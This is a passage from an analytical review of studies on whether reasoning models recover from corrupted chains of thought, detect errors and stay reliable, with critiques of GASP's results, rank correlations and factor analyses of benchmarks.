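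Self-revision improved far less. In Li and colleagues' tests, R1-Qwen-1.5B's score when asked to correct its own wrong GSM8K solutions rose from 0.2% to 6.1%. The best model, Qwen3-8B, went from 4.2% to 10.7%. Low scores are expected on problems the models had just failed, but a model that recovers from almost every inserted error may still correct very few of its own.

### Which parts of GASP matter

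Li and colleagues also trained versions of GASP with one part removed or replaced. These are the full-benchmark results for R1-Qwen-1.5B, one of the two smallest models, and Qwen3-8B, the largest.

| Version | Change | R1-Qwen-1.5B, recoverability (%) | R1-Qwen-1.5B, MR-GSM8K (%) | Qwen3-8B, recoverability (%) | Qwen3-8B, MR-GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No training | 9.8 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 16.2 |
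| ASP | No repairs to imitate | 26.3 | 11.2 | 34.4 | 28.7 |
| GASP-P-FIXED | The polluter doesn't learn | 30.8 | 13.0 | 40.2 | 33.0 |
| GASP-T | GPT-5 writes the repairs | 35.5 | 15.1 | 46.4 | 38.7 |
| GASP-P-GPT-5 | GPT-5 writes the corruptions | 74.2 | 40.8 | 83.0 | 68.5 |
| GASP | Full method | 78.5 | 43.7 | 85.7 | 72.7 |

Li and colleagues say that the learning polluter creates a curriculum, with corruptions that get harder as the agent improves. Training with corruptions from GPT-5, which doesn't adapt to the agent, worked nearly as well, so how effective the corruptions are seems to matter more than whether they adapt. The full method still did slightly better, even though GPT-5 also wrote the test corruptions, which should have favoured the agent trained with its corruptions.

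According to the table, GPT-5's repairs helped far less than the model's own. Li and colleagues also found that training on GPT-5's repairs shifted the model's internal activations more and lowered its accuracy more on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But they list only one weight $\lambda$ for each model, so a different weight might have suited GPT-5's repairs better.

For all four models, on both recoverability and MR-GSM8K, the GASP-T score equals 1.35 times the ASP score to the last decimal place. For R1-Qwen-1.5B, for example, 26.3 × 1.35 is 35.5 and 11.2 × 1.35 is 15.1. Separate training runs scored on separate benchmarks would almost never give such a constant ratio by chance, and the paper doesn't comment on it. The pattern is a reason to give the comparison between the two kinds of repair little weight until someone else reproduces it, and to be cautious about the other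 results too.

### Scores that don't fit together

Before training, DeepScaleR-1.5B scored 25.6% on perturbed versions of the problems it reliably solves and 39.2% on the full perturbed set. Both figures can be right only if it did better on perturbed versions of the problems it doesn't reliably solve. If it reliably solved half the problems, for example, it would have to score about 53% on the perturbed versions of the other half. After training, it scored higher on the reliably solved problems (94.3%) than on the full set (67.3%), as expected. The two scores from before training probably come from different set-ups, but the paper doesn't describe a difference.

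On the full set, R1-Qwen-1.5B's recoverability after training (78.5%) is also higher than its clean accuracy (70.3%). The prefix comes from a correct solution, so much of the work is already done at the later cuts, which plausibly explains the difference. Problems the model never solved may also have been excluded, because there was no correct solution to cut.

GASP raised clean accuracy on GSM8K for every model, from 58.7% to 70.3% for R1-Qwen-1.5B and from 84.9% to 93.7% for Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to more cautious reasoning. However, the untrained models' scores are suspiciously low, and training rewarded the models for finishing within 1,024 tokens and giving their answers in the required format. Learning to do that could raise clean accuracy without any improvement in reasoning. But ASP used the same limit during training and raised R1-Qwen-1.5B's clean accuracy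 by only 1.5 points. Retesting the untrained and trained models with a generous token limit would show which explanation is right.

### What ordinary training does to recovery

Training can change recoverability even when it contains no planted errors. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* includes three controlled experiments on this, all in mathematics.

Li and Goyal trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to imitate chains of thought from a larger teacher, either QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B or AM-Thinking-32B. AM-Thinking-32B has a high benchmark average but recovers only a third of the time. The training data included only chains that led to correct answers. After 300 training steps, AM-Thinking-32B's students recovered significantly less often than the others, although their scores on MATH-500 and guidability were similar.

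Li and Goyal conclude that the weakness lies in the teacher's style of reasoning, not in the correctness of its solutions. One possible explanation is that AM-Thinking-32B's chains contain fewer examples of turning back from a wrong path, but the experiment doesn't test this.

After 400 steps, when further imitation had stopped helping, they gave AM-Thinking-32B's students outcome-only training on about 8,000 clean problems. Recoverability rose by 15.3 to 28.9 points, which closed the gap with the other teachers' students. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by only 5.4 to 7.6 points.

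This seems to conflict with the GASP paper's view that outcome-only training leaves models fragile, but the kind of error may explain the difference. DeepScaleR-1.5B, which is R1-Qwen-1.5B after further reinforcement learning on mathematics, recovers from off-topic digressions much more often than R1-Qwen-1.5B does. Before GASP training, though, it was hardly better at recovering from false equations. So ordinary reinforcement learning may teach a model to return to the question without teaching it to catch a wrong calculation.

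The remaining experiment tested small, carefully selected training sets, because LIMO-32B, which learned from 817 examples, had the worst recoverability of the 15 models. Li and Goyal trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four sets, two with 8,000 and 8,800 examples and two with about 600 and 800. The small sets made recoverability unstable, though not always poor. Versions of the model saved at different points in training had similar MATH-500 scores but very different recoverability. With the large sets, recoverability hardly varied between versions with the same benchmark score. The 8,800-example set contained all the LIMO examples, so those examples don't cause instability by themselves. LIMO-32B's low score may be partly due to when its training happened to stop.

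### Training on a wrong first step

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler version of training on corrupted reasoning. They had GPT-4o-mini write a first step with one error, placed it at the start of Qwen3-4B's answer, and rewarded Qwen3-4B for reaching the right result. They compared calculation errors, such as a flipped sign, with reasoning errors, such as a misapplied rule. Each score comes from 100 problems.

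| Training | Clean problems (%) | Problems with a wrong first step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| Clean problems only | 41 | 19 |
| Calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| Reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| Both kinds of error | 41 | 24 |

Compared with clean training, training on both kinds of error did not lower the score on clean problems and raised the score on corrupted ones by five points. But with 100 problems, each score has a standard error of about four points, so the gain could easily be chance. The paper's abstract calls the gain substantial, while its discussion says that the overlapping error bars prevent strong conclusions. The abstract also says that clean training made the model less robust, but this claim is based on a difference of one problem.

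The training was probably too light to test the idea fairly. It ran for 150 steps and compared only two attempts per problem. At a success rate of 20%, both attempts have the same outcome 68% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those pairs. Amjith and colleagues also capped attempts at 1,024 tokens in training. If a similar cap applied in testing, it could help explain why Qwen3-4B solved only 31% of the clean problems. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scores 92.1% on MATH-500, the set these problems come from.

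### Starting from the model's own failures

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, used errors that the model had made itself. Their main aim was to get more out of problems that a model almost always solves. For a problem with success rate $p$, the standard deviation of the reward is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.22 at a success rate of 95% and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at 50%. The larger it is, the more the model can learn.

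They had R1-Qwen-1.5B attempt each of the 7,500 MATH training problems 128 times, and picked the 2,147 problems it had solved 121 to 127 times. For each, they took one failed attempt and tested how often the model recovered when it continued from the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. They kept the opening with a recovery rate closest to 50% and trained the model to continue from it, rewarding only correct answers. Another version used less compute by cutting every failed attempt off at the halfway point.

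The recovery test uses 131 MATH-500 problems that every model in the comparison sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The last three columns give accuracy on these problems when a model starts from the question alone, continues from the first 30% of a failed attempt, or continues from the first 30% of a successful one.

| Training | Average on five benchmarks (%) | Question alone (%) | After a failed opening (%) | After a successful opening (%) |
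|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| The 2,147 problems without openings | 40.7 | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0 | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| Failed openings, length chosen by recovery rate | 44.5 | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Failed openings, cut at half | 44.3 | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

Training on failed openings raised the benchmark average about as much as training on new problems, but only training on failed openings improved recovery. The model trained on new problems became better at mathematics but lost more accuracy after a failed opening than the untrained model, 16.9 points compared with 12.0. This is good evidence that better problem-solving doesn't by itself improve recovery. A second round of training on fresh failed openings raised the benchmark average slightly, from 44.5% to 45.0%.

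The recovery rates aren't perfectly comparable, because each model continued from its own failed attempts. The first 30% of a failed attempt may also contain no error. Kim and colleagues tested only one small model, and only on mathematics.

After a successful opening, the model trained on failed openings of chosen length scored 4.8 points lower than the untrained model (last column), while after a failed opening it scored 8.6 points higher. On problems like these, it would score higher overall only if more than about 36% of the openings it received were failed ones. A model that continues mostly sound work could therefore lose more than it gains, though Kim and colleagues call the trade-off mild. Li and colleagues report no such test for GASP, whose agent also trains on corrupted passages and so could have learned to rely less on correct ones.

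## Whether the three scores measure three abilities or one

Testers can have reason to report recoverability, diagnosability and reliability separately even if the scores don't reflect independent abilities. If the abilities were independent, a model's score on one test would not help predict its scores on the others. Schools mark reading and arithmetic separately because some pupils do well in only one, even though pupils who do well in one usually do well in the other.

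The abilities could also be distinct but related. The argument for at least some separation has three premises:

1. The tests demand different things of a model.
2. Models rank differently on them.
3. Noise, the selection of problems and the format of the tests don't produce those differences.

### Different demands

The tests require different outputs, but these can depend on the same skill. In the pens problem, a model needs to know that 5 × 12 = 60 to recover from "5 × 12 = 72", to mark that line as wrong, and to answer a question about "5 pakcs of 12 pens". If multiplication were the only difficulty, the three scores would rise and fall together. The different demands therefore show only that the scores could vary independently.

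The three scores sometimes measure different abilities. Yang and colleagues found models that recognised irrelevant passages but didn't recover from them, and Yin Li found a model that corrected more errors than it detected. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports a strong but incomplete relationship between solving a problem and finding the first error in a given solution to it. In some cases the model solved the problem but named the wrong step, and in two others it failed to solve the problem but correctly accepted a sound solution. Those last two cases are weak evidence of a separate ability, since a model that accepts almost every solution would also accept the sound ones.

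Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Chen who studied role labels) tested the point more directly through training experiments in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained three small models in two ways, either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge whether their own solutions were right. The models then judged solutions written by R1-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Judging accuracy, untrained (%) | Trained to solve (%) | Trained to judge (%) |
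|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training models to solve problems had no consistent effect on how well they judged. But models trained to judge were about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, with averages over six benchmarks differing by at most 1.5 points.

If solving and judging were one ability, training in either should improve both, whereas if they were independent, it should improve only the one trained. The results fit neither view well. The two kinds of training improved the 7B model's judging almost equally, so the asymmetry may not hold for larger models. The models gave only a verdict on each solution, so the experiment tested whether they could detect errors, not whether they could locate them.

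### Different rankings

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* calls recoverability "largely orthogonal" to benchmark performance. It reports no correlation, but its tables contain the scores needed to calculate one. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks on two scores, the rank correlation over $n$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For the 15 models' mathematics benchmarks and recoverability on shared questions, the squared differences add up to 676, so

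$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 676}{15 \times 224} \approx -0.21$$

The table compares this with other correlations from the same paper's scores. The intervals are approximate.

| Scores compared | Models | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmarks and recoverability, shared questions | 15 | −0.21 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Mathematics benchmarks and recoverability, each model's own questions | 15 | 0.00 | −0.51 to 0.51 |
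| Coding benchmarks and recoverability, shared questions | 14 | −0.40 | −0.77 to 0.16 |
| Mathematics benchmarks and guidability, shared questions | 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 to 0.95 |
| Recoverability in mathematics and in coding, shared questions | 14 | 0.93 | 0.80 to 0.98 |

The data show no clear relation between benchmark scores and recoverability, but they don't rule one out. The first interval includes both a fairly strong negative relation and a modest positive one. The result also depends heavily on one model, AM-Thinking-32B, which ranks first on the benchmarks and second to last on recoverability. It contributes a quarter of the 676, and without it the correlation is −0.05.

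A close positive relation looks unlikely. Guidability follows the benchmarks closely, and ten models were enough to show it. Recoverability also seems to be a stable property of a model, at least under this protocol, because models rank in nearly the same order in mathematics as in coding.

The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the models as unrelated. DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B are both further-trained versions of R1-Qwen-1.5B, and several other models learned from the same teachers. Even if the models were unrelated and the observed correlation were zero, we would need about 44 models to rule out a true correlation stronger than 0.3 in either direction.

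The ranking of models may also depend on the protocol. Li and Goyal tested five of the same models as von Recum and colleagues, who also tested off-topic openings. The rank correlation between the two sets of mathematics scores is only 0.10. R1-Qwen-32B does best of the five in one paper and second worst in the other. Five models are too small a sample to prove much, but if further tests confirm the result, recoverability covers more than one ability.

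### Recovery and diagnosis in the same nine models

The rankings so far compare recoverability with problem-solving, not with diagnosability. Von Recum and colleagues come closest to comparing recoverability and diagnosability directly, because they gave the same nine models a recovery test and an error-location test. They don't correlate the two sets of scores, but readers can do so from their tables. The recovery test used logic puzzles with inserted wrong steps. The location test was BIG-Bench Mistake, which includes some of the same kinds of puzzle.

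The rank correlation between recovery and average location accuracy is 0.65 after one wrong step and 0.85 after five. After one wrong step, eight of the nine models recover between 94% and 100% of the time, so their ranking depends on tiny differences. Recovery rates vary more after five wrong steps, which makes the 0.85 correlation more informative, although its interval still runs from about 0.44 to 0.97.

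Recovery after five wrong steps and location accuracy tend to rise together, but model size could explain much of that. Parameter count has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the first score and 0.80 with the second. If the two scores were related only through size, their expected correlation would be about 0.94 × 0.80, or 0.75.

One model, Llama-Nemotron-8B, departs clearly from the pattern. It recovers 96.8% of the time after one wrong step but has the lowest average location accuracy of the nine models, at 24%. R1-Qwen-1.5B locates slightly more errors, 27%, but recovers only 63.4% of the time. Llama-Nemotron-8B's score of 1.4% on word sorting suggests that it may have trouble with the answer format, so this contrast is weaker evidence for separate abilities than it appears.

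Format is hard to rule out as a cause of differences between the scores. A diagnosability test requires a step number and sometimes an explanation in a fixed layout, while the other two tests require only a final answer. A better design would measure each ability in at least two formats. If scores for the same ability in different formats agreed more closely than scores for different abilities in the same format, format would not be the main cause of the differences. None of the studies discussed here did this for all three tests.

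### Failures that selection produces

The filter for the clean-solved subset keeps some problems that a model solves only some of the time, so the model may later fail them even without corruption.

Suppose a model's chance $p$ of solving a problem varies evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. A problem with chance $p$ passes a filter of $n$ correct attempts out of $n$ with probability $p^n$. Among the problems that pass, the chance of a correct answer on the next attempt is

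$$P(\text{correct again} \mid n \text{ out of } n) = \frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\cdot p\;dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp} = \frac{1/(n+2)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

| Filter | Expected accuracy on a new clean attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 2/3, or 67% |
| 4 out of 4 | 5/6, or 83% |
| 8 out of 8 | 9/10, or 90% |

If the filter keeps only problems the model solved in all four attempts, the score would fall from 100% to 83% on a retest even with nothing corrupted. The drop is smaller when most problems are either very easy or impossible for the model, because few problems then pass the filter by luck.

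To control for this, the tester cuts the chain of thought at the same place, leaves the prefix uncorrupted, and has the model continue as many times as in the real test. The difference between the two scores is the effect of the corruption. The control has to use new continuations, because the attempts that passed the filter were all correct by definition.

Li and Goyal didn't run exactly this control, but selection can explain very little of their results on shared questions, and it can't account for LIMO-32B's 29.3%. Qwen3-1.7B got 98.4% right after the digression. Unless the digression helped, it would have scored at least about that high without one, so selection can account for less than two points. The 15 models had also answered each shared question correctly in all 120 attempts, eight per model. When the models continued from a stronger model's correct opening on fully solvable questions,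 they scored between 98.1% and 99.7%. That test is close to the missing control, although a correct opening may help.

It also cannot explain the recovery rates of 12% to 15% in the GASP paper, but it may affect how the tests relate to one another. Before training, the same four models had a rank correlation between recoverability and diagnosability on MR-GSM8K of 0.8 on clean-solved problems and −0.8 on the full benchmark. A random ordering of four models gives a correlation of 0.8 or higher one time in six, so neither figure is good evidence about whether the two scores are related. Of the work covered here, only the GASP paper runs all three tests on the same models, and it reports no correlations between them.

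### How noise hides a relation

A score of 75% on 200 independent questions has a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 0.06$$

or six points either way. Li and Goyal average over five cut positions, which reduces the error somewhat. The margin would be 2.7 points if those were 1,000 separate questions, but a model that fails a question at one position is probably more likely to fail it at another. The true margin is therefore somewhere between 2.7 and 6 points. Qwen3-32B's 71.8% and R1-Qwen-7B's 73.5% are effectively tied, while the gap between AM-Thinking-32B's 33.4% and Qwen3-1.7B's 98.4% is far too large to be chance.

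Random error also weakens correlations. Let $R_x$ and $R_y$ be the repeatability of two tests, meaning the correlation between two runs of the same test on the same models. Then

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

If two tests measured exactly the same ability, each with a repeatability of 0.5, their scores would correlate at only 0.5, which a tester could easily mistake for evidence of two abilities.

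Noise of this kind doesn't explain the lack of a relation in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*. When Li and Goyal took the digressions from other models instead, the recoverability scores had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the original ones. The small number of models is a much bigger problem than noise in each score. In the GASP paper, by contrast, the untrained models' recoverability scores on clean-solved problems span only 2.3 points, so small errors could change their order.

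### The case for a common factor

The model-swapping experiment by von Recum and colleagues gives some support for a common factor, a single underlying ability that raises or lowers several scores together. One model wrote a chain of thought, the testers altered it at the 30% cut, and either the same model or a different one continued it. The table gives the share of problems for which at least five of eight continuations were right.

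| Model that continued | Chain written by R1-Qwen-1.5B (%) | Chain written by R1-Llama-8B (%) | Chain written by QwQ-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

The score changes by about 31 or 32 points when a different model continues the reasoning chain, but by no more than about three when a different model wrote it. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that a model's overall capability is the main factor in robustness.

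The experiment shows that recovery depends mostly on the model that continues. It is weaker evidence that overall capability is the reason, because the three models differ in training as well as size. The way the problems were selected may also lower the smallest model's score, because each problem only had to be answered correctly by all nine models, apparently in one attempt each. If a model's chances of solving the different problems were evenly spread, it would get 67% under this majority rule even if the alteration had no effect on it, which is almost exactly what R1-Qwen-1.5B gets. The real spread is probably less even, since this model was right 90.7% of the time on mathematics after a correct inserted step.

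AM-Thinking-32B fits that conclusion less well, because it has top benchmark scores but recovers poorly from digressions. General capability may matter most after a wrong calculation, which the model has to redo, and less after a change of subject, which it only has to detect.

GASP training rewarded only recovery but raised all three scores, as well as self-revision by about 6 to 8 points, as we would expect if they shared a common factor. But the transfer was much smaller when the model had no repairs to imitate. On clean-solved problems, training without repairs raised recoverability by 22 to 30 points and diagnosability on MR-GSM8K by only 4 to 9, compared with more than 75 for the full method. Imitating Li and colleagues' repairs also trains the model to point out mistakes, so much of the joint gain may come from training two skills at once.

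The critique vector found by Phan and colleagues is better evidence, because a single change inside the model affected both recovery from errors and the ability to locate them, without further training. On ordinary problems, the same change raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about five points on GSM8K and lowered it very slightly on MATH-500, compared with a gain of almost 13 points after inserted errors. These results would fit a shared factor that recovery and diagnosis depend on more than problem-solving does. They could also reflect a general tendency to doubt, which helps whenever there is an error to find.

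### Reliability and task mastery

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) directly defend the common-factor view for reliability in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, arguing that robustness follows automatically once a model masters a task. They tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 configurations that included paraphrases, random added text and different sampling temperatures. They counted a question as robust only if the model gave equivalent outputs in all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

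That figure covers every combination of model and dataset, and the datasets range from judging whether film reviews are positive to graduate-level science, so much of the variance probably comes from models answering more consistently on easy datasets than on hard ones. It doesn't show that two models with equal accuracy on the same dataset are equally robust. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but their robustness was 78% and 56%.

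Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compare their results with a baseline in which a model has the same chance of answering every question in a dataset correctly. On the film reviews, the models had accuracies of 95% to 97% and robustness of 81% to 94%, while the baseline's robustness was only 33% to 54%. But the baseline does not account for differences in difficulty between questions, so a model that always got the same 95% of questions right would beat it easily.

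In the GASP paper, DeepScaleR-1.5B scored only 25.6% before training on perturbed versions of problems it reliably solved, which suggests that mastery does not guarantee robustness. The perturbations were different, and the paper's low scores are suspect for other reasons, but the two results are hard to reconcile.

Reliability may not be a single ability either. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that the type of perturbation made little difference, as if each just added noise. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models on questions with changed vocabulary or sentence structure. The models' ranks hardly moved on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, but some moved by four or five places on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) found that robustness to changes of language was partly separate from robustness to changes of length.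 It tested embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, so the result may not apply to models that reason.

### What factor analysis could settle

Factor analysis is the usual way to estimate how many abilities lie behind a set of scores. It finds the smallest number of underlying factors that closely reproduces the correlations between many tests. None of the factor analyses discussed here includes recoverability, diagnosability and reliability, so the nearest evidence comes from other benchmarks.

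On ordinary benchmarks, a single factor often explains most of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis in which a general factor explained 65.6%, but it also describes an analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, which is roughly consistent with distinct but related abilities.

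Safety benchmarks give a more useful comparison because they measure how a model responds to difficult input, not just whether it can solve a problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight of them across 134 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. One of the three was strictness about refusing requests. Tests of refusing harmful requests lay at the opposite end of this factor from a test of not refusing harmless ones, so models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other.

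Robustness tests could hide a similar trade-off. A model that doubts everything would recover from corrupted prefixes and catch many errors, but it would also reject sound solutions and discard correct reasoning. If a study included only corrupted material, this tendency to doubt would look like a general ability to handle errors. To distinguish the two, the study would need to include sound solutions in the diagnosability test and correct prefixes in the recoverability test, built from the same problems as the corrupted material.

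Such a study would also need many models. The safety analysis had 134, but recoverability tests require access to the chain of thought, which excludes most closed models. There are enough open-weight models, but many are versions of one another, and counting each version as a separate model would overstate the evidence.
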